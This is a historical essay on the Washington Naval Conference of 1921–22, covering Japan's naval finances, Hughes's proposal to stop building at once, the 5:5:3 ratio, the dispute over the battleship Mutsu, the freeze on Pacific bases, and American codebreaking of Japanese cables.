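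The finished fleet would also have been expensive to run. New ships of all kinds took about ¥225 million of the 1922–23 budget, which left roughly ¥170 million for crews, fuel, repairs, dockyards and everything else when only two of the sixteen ships were in service. Japan could have saved some money by retiring older vessels, but each new ship was larger than the one it replaced, and the eight-year limit meant that building costs would continue alongside running costs.

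### The slump, and two ministers' views of it

Japan had prospered during the war by selling goods and shipping to the Allies. The boom ended in a financial panic in the spring of 1920, and the economy did not recover quickly. Government spending nevertheless kept rising for two more budgets, partly on borrowed money. The Diet passed the 1921–22 budget a year into the slump, without a formal vote count in either house. It attached a resolution warning that public discipline was deteriorating because people found it hard to make a living.

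In February 1919, before the panic, Katō Tomosaburō told a budget subcommittee of the Diet that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, it was "a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". He spent the next year getting the full eight-eight program approved. The two positions are consistent if he wanted a strong navy but did not believe Japan could win a race, or if he expected to need ships to bargain with. Asada describes him as hoping for a convenient chance to stop the competition and says the American invitation must have seemed a godsend.

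Katō set out his reasoning most fully in a message he dictated in Washington on 27 December 1921 for Ide Kenji, his vice-minister in Tokyo. He argued that national defence was not the business of the armed services alone, because a modern war would require the efforts of the whole nation. Japan also could not fight without money. The United States was the only country with which war seemed likely, and a war against it would cost far more than the war against Russia had. Japan would have to borrow abroad, but only the United States could lend enough. He concluded that Japan could not fight the United States even if their fleets were equally strong. He wanted Japan to keep its forces in proportion to its national strength, develop its economy and use diplomacy to avoid war. Koike quotes another part of the message, in which Katō told Ide to prepare for the day when civilians would run the navy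 ministry.

Katō Kanji drew the opposite conclusion from the same economic facts. He argued that the United States could keep a modest navy in peacetime because its industry could quickly build a larger one after war broke out. Japan could not build that quickly, so it needed its ships beforehand and had to win early. His argument was reasonable if war was coming anyway, but it was weaker as a case for the eight-eight program because American industry could also outbuild Japan before a war.

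Finance minister Takahashi Korekiyo became prime minister in November 1921 after Hara's assassination. He wanted to spend less on the armed services and more on education and public works. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes him as saying, "We must be frugal where we can be frugal." He later told the Diet that the conference allowed Japan to cut military spending and "have a little surplus for the future".

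The savings were real but came slowly. Koike shows that in 1922–23 the navy moved ¥35 million of its capital-ship money to other vessels, mostly cruisers and destroyers. The following year, according to the Ministry of Finance, cuts to the army and navy freed a net ¥71 million. Together with savings elsewhere in government, this helped pay for debt reduction, tax cuts, flood control and an extra ¥30 million for compulsory schooling. If the 15 percent in Hansard is a share of the general account, the navy was spending about ¥240 million by 1924–25, roughly half its 1921–22 budget. Takei Daisuke, a naval paymaster who had attended the conference, wrote that it was no exaggeration to call the treaty an unexpected saviour of Japan's finances.

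### The options before the conference

According to Maurer, Japanese naval leaders prepared positions ranging from finishing the eight-eight program to a naval holiday that would freeze every country's fleet at its existing size. Between these were an eight-six fleet of fourteen capital ships and an eight-four fleet of twelve. Just before the conference, they decided they could accept almost any of these positions, even if it meant giving up most of the program, as long as Japan had 70 percent of American capital-ship strength.

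Koike finds less agreement among the naval staff, who had not chosen between completing the eight-eight fleet and securing a naval ratio. Vice-Admiral Takeshita Isamu wanted the full fleet whatever other countries did, while Katō Kanji and his allies put the ratio first. A committee studying arms limitation formally gave priority to the ratio, and its resolution of July 1921 stated that Japan "absolutely requires a naval ratio of 70 per cent or above". But Koike thinks its members really hoped to finish the program and then keep the ratio as well.

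Katō Tomosaburō ignored the resolution because he wanted a free hand. Hara had chosen him to lead the naval negotiations because he believed no civilian could restrain the admirals. In September the two men agreed that Hara would look after the navy ministry in Katō's absence and would support the naval budget after any agreement. Katō was therefore ready to give up ships but wanted some protection against unlimited cuts afterwards.

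He also had to prepare without knowing what the Americans would propose. Just before the conference opened, he telegraphed his vice-minister that the American government was still keeping its plan secret. *加藤友三郎 1861～1923年* (2011), a note from the archives of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, quotes the telegram.

### Whether Japan would have cut the program anyway

Without a treaty, Japan would probably have delayed or cancelled many of the ten ships it had not started. The navy had already considered smaller fleets, and Takahashi's government was looking for savings. It cut the 1922–23 budget to ¥110 million below the previous year's and postponed new projects.

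There is much less evidence that Japan was about to stop building. In November 1921 the government cut the navy's estimate for the next year from ¥479 million to ¥394 million, but according to the Dutch note, this did not affect the eight-eight program. That does not prove that Japan meant to keep building, since cancelling ships as the conference was starting would have given away a bargaining chip. But the Diet had funded the program through a year and a half of depression, and four of the ships were already under construction. Japan might well have finished these four and slowed the rest.

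American building had helped to enlarge the Japanese program, since the Diet voted for the three battleships of 1917 in answer to the Americans, and it then made the enlarged program inadequate. Koike argues that it was rational for the navy to negotiate in 1921, before its strength relative to the United States fell too far and before the country's finances collapsed. Both dangers mattered, but the navy risked losing relative strength only because the Americans were building.

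The navy's conditions are further evidence that lack of money was not the only reason to stop. If it had been, the American fleet's size would not have mattered, and Japan could have cancelled its ships unilaterally. Instead, its leaders would give up most of the program only if they got a satisfactory ratio. They may have been seeking a large concession for ships they expected to lose anyway, but the admirals' anger over the difference between 60 and 70 percent suggests that most of them were serious about the ratio.

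Katō seems to have been influenced more by American wealth than by the fifteen unfinished American ships. Nearly three years before Hughes offered to scrap them, Katō had told the Diet that Japan could not compete, and the argument in his December message would have held even if Congress had cancelled half of them. The American program still made the problem urgent. If the United States had been rich but had no ships under construction, the threat would have been distant, and Katō would have had a harder time persuading his navy to give up its plans.

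## Hughes's opening proposal and the stop-now rule

On 12 November 1921 Hughes offered to scrap 845,740 tons of American capital ships, counting the unfinished ones at their full planned weight. He asked Britain to give up 583,375 tons and Japan 448,928. The United States could offer the most because it had the most under construction, and Hughes also used the unfinished ships to argue for a favourable ratio. President Harding talked privately of building them if the other governments refused.

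### How the plan was made

When the State Department asked the navy for a plan, the General Board replied that the United States needed a fleet as large as Britain's and twice as large as Japan's. Braisted (1994), in Goldstein and Maurer's volume, adds that if Britain and Japan kept their alliance, the Board wanted a fleet equal to theirs combined. The Board also insisted on finishing the 1916 program as part of any agreement.

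The limits the Board had in mind would have restricted construction very little. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the three countries would have kept completing capital ships, mostly those whose keels they had already laid, until the American and British battle fleets reached 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet 600,000. Hughes later proposed to leave Britain 604,450 tons of existing ships. Under the Board's ceiling, Britain could have added nine more ships of the size he assumed for its new battlecruisers. Japan would have had room for all seven ships it was building or collecting material for. The United States would have finished all fifteen of its own, then had to retire a few older ships to get back under a million tons.

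Hughes found the navy's later suggestions too high as well. He turned for advice to Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, and William Pratt, then a captain on the General Board. With their help, the American delegation settled on a plan to stop building at once. The other delegates were Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, and Senators Lodge and Oscar Underwood, who led the Republicans and Democrats in the Senate. Raza (2022), in *Reporting the Battle for Peace*, notes that the administration wanted to avoid repeating Wilson's failure to win over the Senate in 1919. Including both party leaders was an obvious precaution.

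Buckley (1994), also in Goldstein and Maurer's volume, describes five courses open to the administration. It could finish the 1916 program and fortify American islands in the Pacific, finish the program without the fortifications, or drop the ships without a treaty. A fourth course was to finish some of the ships, join the Anglo-Japanese alliance, and divide Asia into spheres of influence. The fifth was to trade the unfinished ships for an end to the alliance and to British and Japanese naval building.

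Buckley thinks Congress would have refused to pay for the first two courses and would have opposed an alliance as it had opposed the League. Dropping the ships unilaterally would have saved the money but gained no concessions. He concedes the United States might have had a stronger hand if it had finished the program and negotiated in, say, 1926, but few Americans would have supported building an expensive fleet only to scrap it.

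Hughes kept the plan secret until he read it out. Even the American delegation's advisory committee seems to have had little influence. One member remarked in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Discussion Limitation Armaments* that the delegation relied on it "only to a small extent".

The secrecy mattered because the proposal was much more drastic than expected. Maurer writes that most informed observers assumed an agreement would let the Americans finish the 1916 program. The British delegation therefore expected to build new ships too, and Japan's naval leaders did not anticipate drastic cuts. Without warning, foreign admirals could not prepare objections, and their governments could not rush to finish ships before the cutoff.

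### What Harding meant to do if the others refused

About a month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that the Americans would at first talk "sweetly and patiently" to the other naval powers. If that failed, he would tell them that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

Lodge dined with Harding on 12 October, while officials were still drafting the proposal. In his diary entry, which Maurer quotes, Lodge wrote that the president wanted the six battlecruisers built and felt a great need to open with an offer that would satisfy public opinion at home and force the other governments to answer. Lodge was certain that Britain and Japan would refuse. If they did, he wrote, the American position would be clear and the responsibility would lie with them.

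Eight days later Harding gave similar instructions to Hughes and to Edwin Denby, the secretary of the navy. Roosevelt's diary records that he wanted a proposal that would "prove the honesty of our intentions to the country". If a foreign government rejected it, Congress would support the administration's plans.

These private remarks suggest that Harding did not regard his threat to build as a bluff. They are better evidence than his public statements because he was not addressing London or Tokyo. But he could not start a race without Congress, which was in no hurry to help in early October. The Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *America and Armaments* reported that Senators Borah and Atlee Pomerene were about to press Harding to stop all work on warships during the conference. The House Appropriations Committee had virtually decided to postpone the next year's army and navy budgets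 until after the conference. Harding's fallback plan would therefore work only if a refusal changed the mood in Congress.

### What each country would give up

Hughes proposed four principles to the conference. The three countries would abandon all their capital ship programs, "either actual or projected", and scrap some of their older ships. The plan would generally take into account the existing strength of each navy. Strength would be measured by capital-ship tonnage, and each country would be allowed smaller warships in proportion to that tonnage.

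| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to scrap or cancel | 15 (618,000 tons) | 4 (172,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 (227,740 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) |
| Total to give up | 30 (845,740 tons) | 23 (583,375 tons) | 17 (448,928 tons) |
| Further planned ships to abandon | None listed | None listed | 8 (no tonnage given) |
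| Ships to keep | 18 (500,650 tons) | 22 (604,450 tons) | 10 (299,700 tons) |
| Ceiling for replacement fleet | 500,000 tons | 500,000 tons | 300,000 tons |

The three totals add up to 1,878,043 tons. The Associated Press (1921) gave this tonnage with a count of 66 ships, which many later accounts repeat. The count leaves out the four new British battlecruisers, although the tonnage includes them, so the correct number is 70. A historian quoted in Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) wrongly includes those four ships among the 66.

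By these figures the United States would give up 63 percent of its tonnage built or building, Japan 60 percent and Britain 49 percent. But the old ships were worth much less than the new ones, and Britain had already scrapped some of the old ships on its list. The United States was offering 57 percent of the new tonnage that the three countries would give up.

Much of that American tonnage did not exist yet. If each unfinished American ship counts only in proportion to the work done on it, the fifteen amounted to about 167,000 tons in July 1921 and perhaps 220,000 by the time Hughes spoke. Britain had not laid the keels of its four ships, and Japan had begun five of its seven.

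Besides capital ships, the proposal allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 90,000 of submarines and 80,000 of aircraft carriers, and gave Japan three-fifths as much in each category. It set no limit on naval aircraft, because manufacturers could easily convert commercial aircraft to military use. Hughes left France and Italy for later discussion.

Other clauses closed loopholes. The three governments could not begin replacing capital ships for ten years, and after that they could replace a ship only once it was 17 years old. They could not make hull sections, engines or guns for a new ship before authorizing it, so that they could not stockpile parts during those ten years. They also could not sell warships to other navies, buy them abroad or build them for foreign customers. Each government would report the names, dates and tonnage of its new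 ships to the others, but the plan did not provide for inspectors.

### How the yardstick changed the result

The ratio depended heavily on which ships one counted. The figures below show British and Japanese tonnage as a percentage of American tonnage.

| What is counted | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| All finished ships, including those to scrap | 139 | 63 |
| Finished ships to keep | 121 | 60 |
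| Ships to keep, plus the new ships to scrap at full tonnage | 69 | 53 |
| The same, plus Japan's eight planned ships | 69 | About 82 |
| Hughes's ceilings for the replacement fleets | 100 | 60 |

Britain had the larger fleet if only finished ships were counted, because it had inherited so many from the war, but adding ships under construction put the United States ahead. In the third row, the American total is 1,118,650 tons, against 776,450 for Britain and 588,800 for Japan. If Hughes had used the British battlecruisers' design weight of about 48,000 tons each instead of 43,000, Britain's total would have risen only from 69 to 71 percent of the American one.

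Japan's tonnage compared best with America's if planned ships also counted. The proposal gives no tonnage for the eight ships Japan had planned but not started. If they had averaged about 41,300 tons, as the seven newer ships did, they would have added 330,400 tons and raised Japan from 53 to 82 percent of the American total. They would probably have been larger, since four of them were to carry 18-inch guns.

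As the last step shows, Hughes could not give credit for plans, because any of the three governments could then have improved its position immediately by announcing more ships. Britain, for example, could have answered with the four battleships it had talked about but not authorized, which at 43,000 tons each would have raised its share from 69 to 85 percent.

Even so, the plans would have mattered if the talks had failed. Buckley gives an estimate that completing all three programs would have produced a ratio of 10 to 11 to 9 for the United States, Britain and Japan in 1928. He must be allowing Britain many more ships than the four it had ordered. Maurer says the British government was resigned to building at least eight and perhaps twelve. The large American lead in the third row therefore reflects the programs as they stood at the time, and the other two governments could have reduced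 it if they had been willing to pay.

Hughes's calculation gave unfinished ships partial credit. The Australian Press Association explained that a ship 50 percent complete counted as half a ship of its size. In a State Department telegram that November, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes wrote that on this basis the ratio between the United States and Japan "would be nearer 10–5 than 10–6", and he presented the offer of 10 to 6 as generous.

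Hughes also insisted in the telegram that he had not selected a ratio for Japan but had taken existing strength as it stood. This was only partly true, because he had to decide which old ships were still worth counting, and that choice could change the ratio. If the work on the American ships, perhaps 220,000 tons, is added only to the ships he proposed to keep, British strength is about 84 percent of American strength. If the older ships count too, it is about 107 percent. Hughes had to choose equality, which was a reasonable settlement because it lies between the two figures.

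### Why count existing ships at all

The alternative was to ask how large a navy each country needed. The answers were incompatible, as the Japanese and American calculations for a Pacific war had shown, and each government could defend its own indefinitely. Balfour also told the conference that the British Empire, unlike the United States, depended entirely on its communications by sea.

Hughes believed that any argument based on national needs would restart the competition. He wrote in the telegram that to ask for a higher ratio on "general assumptions of national needs" was "simply to go back to competitive building". The General Board's proposal supports this view, since the Board began with what the United States needed and arrived at a million tons.

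Outsiders could at least check a navy's existing strength. Hughes later told the French ambassador that American, British and Japanese naval officers had compared their calculations and found no important difference in the figures, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921). They disagreed only on whether to count ships under construction. This dispute was serious, but far narrower than one over the three powers' defence needs.

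Hughes told the ambassador that the American government could not ignore the construction already done, which was "manifestly a part of her naval strength", and he would not give way on this point. The 1916 program affected the terms most directly by letting the United States claim credit in the ratio for ships it was offering to destroy. It could not have made that argument if the fifteen ships had only been planned.

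Under the rule, a ship that was 98 percent complete on the day of the cutoff counted for almost a whole ship in the ratio, but its owner had to scrap it. If the builders had finished it a week earlier, the owner could have kept it. The United States benefited from the cutoff, because it had completed the *Maryland* only that summer and Hughes put it on the list of ships to keep. Japan soon claimed the same treatment for the *Mutsu*, and eventually got it.

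Governments that expect a stop-now rule have every reason to build faster before it takes effect. Hughes limited this problem by surprising everyone, and for smaller warships he backdated the cutoff. Each country could finish any cruiser, destroyer or submarine whose keel it had laid by 11 November, the day before he spoke, so nobody could start new ones in response. The Spectator's editorial *The Washington Conference* described the plan as an attempt to "antedate" the naval holiday. The method would be harder to use a second time, since governments would remember that unfinished ships had earned credit and finished ones had been kept.

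### How the speech put pressure on Britain and Japan

Hughes spoke to an audience that included the members of Congress and some four hundred journalists. He began with the failures of the peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907, which had both discussed limits on armaments but produced only resolutions calling for further study. The great powers had then continued their arms race until the war. He told the delegates that they could no longer content themselves "with investigations, with statistics, with reports". This made it awkward for anyone to use the natural delaying tactic of referring his plan to a committee of experts.

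Hughes then named the ships. He offered to scrap the fifteen unfinished American ones before turning to what Britain and Japan should give up. The journalist William Allen White called it "the most intensely dramatic moment I have ever witnessed".

Hughes's threat was implicit. He said that if the present construction went ahead, other countries would build ships to match it, and the race would continue "so long as ability to continue lasts". The delegates knew that the United States could continue longest. Lloyd George and Katō had already admitted that their countries could not afford an unlimited contest with it.

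Making the offer in public may have strengthened the American threat more than further work on the ships would have. In the earlier example with invented numbers, country B stood to lose 50 if country A finished its squadron. If B thought there was a 0.3 chance of this, it would concede at most 15 to prevent it. Now suppose A makes a generous offer in public, and a refusal would anger A's legislature enough to raise the chance of A finishing the squadron to 0.6. Refusing would then leave B with an expected loss of 30, so A would have doubled its leverage without any more work on the ships. Harding had roughly this in mind when he told Hughes and Denby that a refusal should bring Congress behind him.

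The pressure worked best against an outright refusal. A government that accepted the plan in general but objected to details could avoid most of the blame, and Congress might then remain unlikely to fund a naval race. Both Britain and Japan took this course. At the next session, on 15 November, Balfour accepted the plan "in spirit and in principle", as The Spectator reported, and called the proposed proportions between the three navies acceptable. Katō also accepted it in principle but said Japan would suggest some changes.

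The Japanese delegates had three days to reply. In a much later conversation, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*, the Japanese ambassador said they had meant only to express general agreement, not to commit to a ratio for smaller ships. He said they could not have taken any other position so soon after Hughes's "bombshell". The surprise helped Hughes get quick agreement on the principle, but it did not settle the details.

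### How far the offer was aimed at Americans

Maurer argues that Hughes's proposal was meant to help the administration regain the initiative in its domestic fight for a larger navy, and he agrees with the historian Roger Dingman that domestic politics chiefly shaped it. The October diaries support this view. Harding wanted an offer that would satisfy the country, and Lodge expected foreign governments to reject it. Raza adds that the administration wanted to outflank Borah, and that Hughes and Harding, who owned a newspaper, used the press to influence public opinion.

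Buckley also stresses domestic politics, but in his account the administration had a program that neither Congress nor the public wanted to continue, and Hughes turned this weakness into a diplomatic asset. On this reading, the administration expected to lose many of the ships anyway and wanted something in return, whereas Maurer argues that Harding hoped a refusal would save them.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Harding could have wanted the battlecruisers in October and also have known that Congress might not pay for them. The offer suited him either way. If Britain and Japan accepted, he would save money and get credit for succeeding where Wilson had failed, and if they refused, he would have a stronger case for asking Congress to finish the ships.

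Hughes's offer was far more detailed than it needed to be if it was aimed only at Americans. Borah's original proposal to halve naval building for five years was already popular, and it required no ratio or list of ships. Hughes instead presented detailed rules on replacement dates, spare parts and foreign sales, which few voters would have noticed and which mattered only if the other governments signed. He also told his ambassador in Tokyo to do his utmost to stop Japan from insisting on a higher ratio, which he would have had little reason to do if the administration hoped for a refusal.

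Domestic politics is a good explanation for the size and publicity of Hughes's offer, but a weaker one for its terms. Hughes chose a measure of naval strength that gave the United States equality with Britain and a clear lead over Japan, and he wanted both governments to accept it. To win their agreement, he offered to scrap all six battlecruisers that Harding had wanted.

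## The bargaining over the ratio and the battleship Mutsu

In December 1921 Japan accepted 60 percent of American capital-ship strength in return for a freeze on American and British bases in the western Pacific. It also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had proposed to scrap. To restore the balance, the United States finished two battleships it had offered to give up, and Britain gained the right to build two more. American codebreakers read the Japanese government's instructions during the talks. This probably made Hughes more confident without greatly changing the result.

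### Japan asks for 70 percent

Hughes's opening speech left Katō Tomosaburō "dumbfounded", according to Asada, but he decided at once that Japan had no choice but to accept. He still began by asking for 70 percent, which his navy had long considered the minimum for defence. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) describes two press meetings that Katō held on 17 November. At the first he insisted that 70 percent was absolutely necessary. A few hours later he said that Japan should have "slightly greater than sixty per cent".

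Two days later the government in Tokyo suggested that Japan reach 70 percent by keeping the *Mutsu* and an older battleship, the *Aki*, without asking the Americans to scrap more ships. Hughes had proposed to leave Japan ten ships totaling 299,700 tons, or 60 percent of the American total. Adding the *Mutsu*'s 33,800 tons would have raised Japan's share to 67 percent, and adding the *Aki*'s roughly 20,000 tons would have brought it to just over 70.

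Charles Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, thought the Japanese government would settle for less. On 17 November Prime Minister Takahashi told him that the government was satisfied with Hughes's proportions, with "slight modifications". By the 23rd Warren saw no reason to make great concessions to Katō, because he did not expect Tokyo to support an extreme position. Hughes replied on the 27th that he would stand by his original proposal.

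The three countries' naval experts could not agree on how to count unfinished ships, so the question went back to Hughes, Balfour and Katō. On 1 December Katō told Balfour that the Japanese public regarded reports of heavy American spending in the Philippines and Guam "as an American menace". He therefore found it hard to consider the ratio separately from the bases. Balfour asked whether an agreement on bases would help him explain 60 percent at home. Katō said it would, and let Balfour tell Hughes. Capistrano argues in a thesis on British policy that Britain mediated between the United States and Japan, as Balfour did here.

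Katō also cabled Tokyo that day, warning that the conference would probably fail if American and British opinion turned against Japan. He expected a naval race to follow, which would leave the Japanese fleet below the 60 percent ratio that Japan was resisting.

This is some of the best evidence that American building capacity influenced Japan, because Japan's chief negotiator wrote it privately before the deal. He evidently expected the Americans to outbuild Japan if the talks failed. But he did not distinguish the fifteen unfinished ships from American wealth in general, and he had a reason to emphasize the danger, since he wanted his government to compromise.

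On 2 December Katō told Hughes and Balfour that the Japanese government and parliament supported his demand for 70 percent. Three days later Hughes was still waiting for an answer from Tokyo, according to the U.S. State Department's record of his talk with the French ambassador.

The Japanese government had made it harder for itself to accept less than 70 percent. It told the delegation that it had "guided certain suitable Japanese newspapers" to support that ratio and could not control public opinion for much longer. On 10 December it dropped the demand and told Katō to accept 60 percent, along with an agreement on Pacific bases to calm opinion at home.

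Katō's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, never accepted this. He had gone behind the minister's back and telegraphed his objections to the naval staff, but the minister had anticipated him and already had the approval of the government and of Tōgō Heihachirō, the admiral who had defeated the Russian fleet in 1905. Asada reports that on the day Japan accepted the ratio, Katō Kanji shouted through tears that for him "war with America starts now".

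### Was the Mutsu finished?

Under the stop-now rule, Japan could keep the *Mutsu* only if it was finished, and Hughes had described it as merely launched. The Australian Press Association reported on 19 November that Japanese newspapers had replied that the navy had already commissioned the ship.

Markle found the *Mutsu*'s commissioning date given as both 12 November, the day Hughes spoke, and 1 December, which would have been too late. Standard histories of the ship now give 24 October. Hughes's naval experts maintained that it was unfinished. Both sides may have been partly right, because a navy can commission a ship, giving it a captain and crew, while workers are still fitting equipment. Maurer describes the *Mutsu* as largely complete and says that Japan hurried to finish it so that the conference would have to accept it.

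Katō made an "earnest plea" for the *Mutsu* because of the intense feeling about it throughout Japan, according to a press dispatch of 14 December in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Popular histories often say that public donations, including some from schoolchildren, helped pay for the ship. The Diet had voted for it in 1917, so the donations can have covered only a small part of the cost. But they would have made it very awkward for any minister to explain agreeing to scrap it.

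Japan was willing to scrap the *Kaga* and the *Tosa*, though they would have been larger and more powerful than the *Mutsu*. Cancelling them would save the money needed to finish them, whereas Japan had already spent nearly all the money for the *Mutsu*.

### The price of keeping it

Hughes's plan would have left each of the three navies with one very recent capital ship: the American *Maryland*, the British *Hood* and the Japanese *Nagato*. If Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, it would have two, both with 16-inch guns. Hughes said on 12 December that the United States and Britain would then "have to build". Navy General Board (the naval history website, not the American panel of officers) recounts the next three days from the official minutes.

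On 13 December Hughes proposed finishing two *Colorado*-class battleships. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable. He said the *Hood* dated from before Jutland, and although designers had altered it as far as they could, they would have built a different ship if they had started after the battle. He asked to build two G3 battlecruisers and offered to scrap more old ships in exchange.

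Katō had no instructions on this but was "willing personally to take the risk of giving his assent". He was clearly more worried about American ships than British ones. Hughes refused because two G3s would have weighed about 96,000 tons, against 65,200 for the two American battleships, and he wanted to limit new British ships to 35,000 tons each.

The next day Balfour offered to scrap four older battleships with 13.5-inch guns if Britain could have the two G3s. Hughes asked him to scrap the battlecruiser *Tiger* too. After two sessions, Balfour gave up the G3s and accepted two 35,000-ton ships in exchange for four old ones. Britain kept the *Tiger*. The three men settled the terms on 15 December.

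Balfour's two-day effort to get a pair of G3s built also suggests that Britain had ordered the ships because it thought it needed them, as the Cabinet had decided in July. *Navy General Board* claims that they were purely bargaining counters, which the Treasury never meant to fund. If so, Balfour had little reason to try to get any of them built.

The table shows what each country added and scrapped because of the *Mutsu*. The American and British totals come from the treaty's lists, which give Japanese ships in metric tons.

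| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet before the exchange | 500,650 tons | 580,450 tons | 299,700 tons (Hughes's proposal) |
| Ships added | *Colorado*, *West Virginia* (65,200 tons) | *Nelson*, *Rodney* (up to 70,000 tons) | *Mutsu* (33,800 tons) |
| Ships scrapped in exchange | *North Dakota*, *Delaware* (40,000 tons) | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion* (91,500 tons) | *Settsu* (about 21,000 tons) |
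| Fleet after the exchange | 525,850 tons | 558,950 tons | 301,320 metric tons |
| Replacement ceiling proposed by Hughes | 500,000 tons | 500,000 tons | 300,000 tons |
| Replacement ceiling in the treaty | 525,000 tons | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons |

Exchanging the *Settsu* for the *Mutsu* should have added nearly 13,000 tons to the Japanese fleet, so the treaty's tonnage figures for some of the other ships must have differed from those in Hughes's proposal. On his original figures, the exchange would have raised the Japanese fleet to about 312,500 tons, or 62 percent of the American fleet. Adding the two American battleships and scrapping two old American ones brought the ratio back to 59 percent.

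The replacement ceilings rose by 5 percent for all three countries, which kept the ratio at 5:5:3. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922) expected Britain and the United States to have fifteen capital ships each in 1942 and Japan nine. If every ship were built to the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons, these fleets would exactly fill the new ceilings of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 tons for Japan.

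Keeping the *Mutsu* gave Japan a powerful battleship but weakened its relative position in the newest ships compared with Hughes's plan, because the exchange let the United States and Britain add similar ships. Under Hughes's plan, Japan and the United States would each have had one battleship with 16-inch guns. After the exchange, Japan had two and the United States three, while Britain, which had none in 1921, would eventually have two.

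### Washington or West Virginia?

The two American battleships saved on 15 December were the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*. Markle names the *Washington* instead of the *West Virginia*, a confusion explained by Hughes's first proposal, which was to keep the *Washington*. As late as May 1922, Austen Chamberlain told Parliament that the Americans had insisted on completing "the 'Washington' and 'Colorado'" or two others of the class (Hansard (1922)).

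The treaty allowed the United States to complete two ships of the "West Virginia class", another name for the *Colorado* class, but did not name them. By October 1922 the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia* were nearing completion, according to press reports in a later issue of the naval digest Underwood had prepared in 1921. The navy sank the unfinished *Washington* as a target in 1924.

Navy General Board attributes the change to Hughes's later suggestion to finish the ship on which the most money had been spent. In July 1921, however, the *Washington* was more complete than the *West Virginia*. The explanation may still be right, because the *West Virginia* was being built faster and spending does not always match physical progress.

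### The Pacific bases

Katō cared more about the bases than about the exact ratio. The treaty froze bases and fortifications in the places it covered as they stood at signing. The three governments could replace worn-out equipment there, but they could not build new bases, strengthen coast defences or enlarge repair facilities.

The United States agreed not to strengthen fortifications in possessions including the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands, but Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same limit for Hong Kong and its island possessions east of 110° longitude, except Australia, New Zealand and islands near Canada. Singapore is west of that line, so Britain could still build its planned base there. Japan agreed not to strengthen fortifications in Formosa, the Pescadores, the Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Ōshima and the Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa.

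The three powers argued for another month over which Japanese islands the freeze would cover. They had announced on 15 December that it would exclude the "islands composing Japan proper", without defining them. The Japanese government assumed that this exempted the Bonins and Amami-Ōshima, while Hughes and Balfour wanted the freeze to cover both. On 10 January Balfour proposed limiting the freeze to a rectangle north of the equator, which would have exempted many British islands while still covering the disputed Japanese ones.

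The Japanese government thought this unfair, but Katō advised it to give way. He pointed out that Japan had accepted 60 percent on condition that the powers froze their bases, so losing one agreement would in theory undo the other. He thought Japan could accept the new terms, insist on the December announcement or withdraw from the ratio, but that only the first was practical.

On 23 January Hughes asked for Okinawa as well. He argued that he could not explain to the Senate why the freeze covered Amami-Ōshima but not an island closer to the Philippines. Tokyo agreed five days later, provided the Aleutians were included, and Hughes accepted the condition on 30 January.

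The United States gave up very little that it was likely to build. Before the conference, Senators Lodge and Underwood had told their fellow delegate Elihu Root that Congress would not pay for the navy's plans in the Pacific. But Katō had spoken of rumours that the Americans were spending vast sums there, so the United States could win a concession by giving up those plans, as in the earlier example of a bluff.

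The promise not to strengthen its Pacific fortifications still bound the United States until at least the end of 1936, even if Congress changed its mind or relations with Japan deteriorated. Stronger fortifications were easy to concede in 1921 because Congress was reluctant to approve them, but they still had value, and the General Board had argued for them.

Japan gave up its demand for a 70 percent ratio partly to prevent the United States from building up its Pacific island bases, where construction had hardly begun. This makes it harder to argue that the fifteen unfinished ships secured Japan's agreement.

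### What the codebreakers read

Herbert Yardley ran a small codebreaking office, later known as the American Black Chamber, which the State and War Departments funded together. It had broken the Japanese diplomatic codes before the conference and sent Hughes translated cables throughout the talks. A U.S. Army history credits Yardley's team with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The most important cables on the ratio, as Markle describes them, were these:

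| Date in 1921 | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Japanese delegation | Proposes 70 percent, and equality in aircraft carriers |
| 19 November | Tokyo | Wants to keep the *Mutsu* and the *Aki*, with options from 70 to 75 percent |
| 28 November | Tokyo | Orders the delegation to avoid a "clash" and sets out its fallback positions |
| 1 December | Katō | Fears that failure would leave Japan below 60 percent |
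| 10 December | Tokyo | Accepts 60 percent, with a freeze on Pacific bases |

In the most revealing cable, dated 28 November, Tokyo still wanted 70 percent but allowed Katō to fall back to 65. If that failed, he could accept 60 percent, provided that Japan kept the *Mutsu* in place of the *Settsu* and the powers limited or froze their Pacific defences. The fourth option was Hughes's original terms, which Tokyo wanted him to avoid if possible.

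A history by the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, concludes that the United States "out-negotiated" Japan because codebreakers learned that Japan would settle for less. The U.S. Army history likewise says that knowing the lowest ratio Japan would accept put the Americans in a powerful position. Markle, more cautiously, thinks the cables mostly confirmed what Hughes already intended to do, since Hughes held to the same ratio throughout.

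The dates support Markle. On 27 November, the day before Tokyo sent its fallback positions, Hughes told Warren that he would not give way. The earlier cables gave no sign that Japan would accept 60 percent, and the options of 19 November suggested that it would not. Hughes's best reasons to expect a compromise were Warren's reports and Katō's remark to the press, neither of which required codebreaking. Deciphering a cable could take from a day to two weeks, so he may not have seen the message of 28 November until the talks were well under way.

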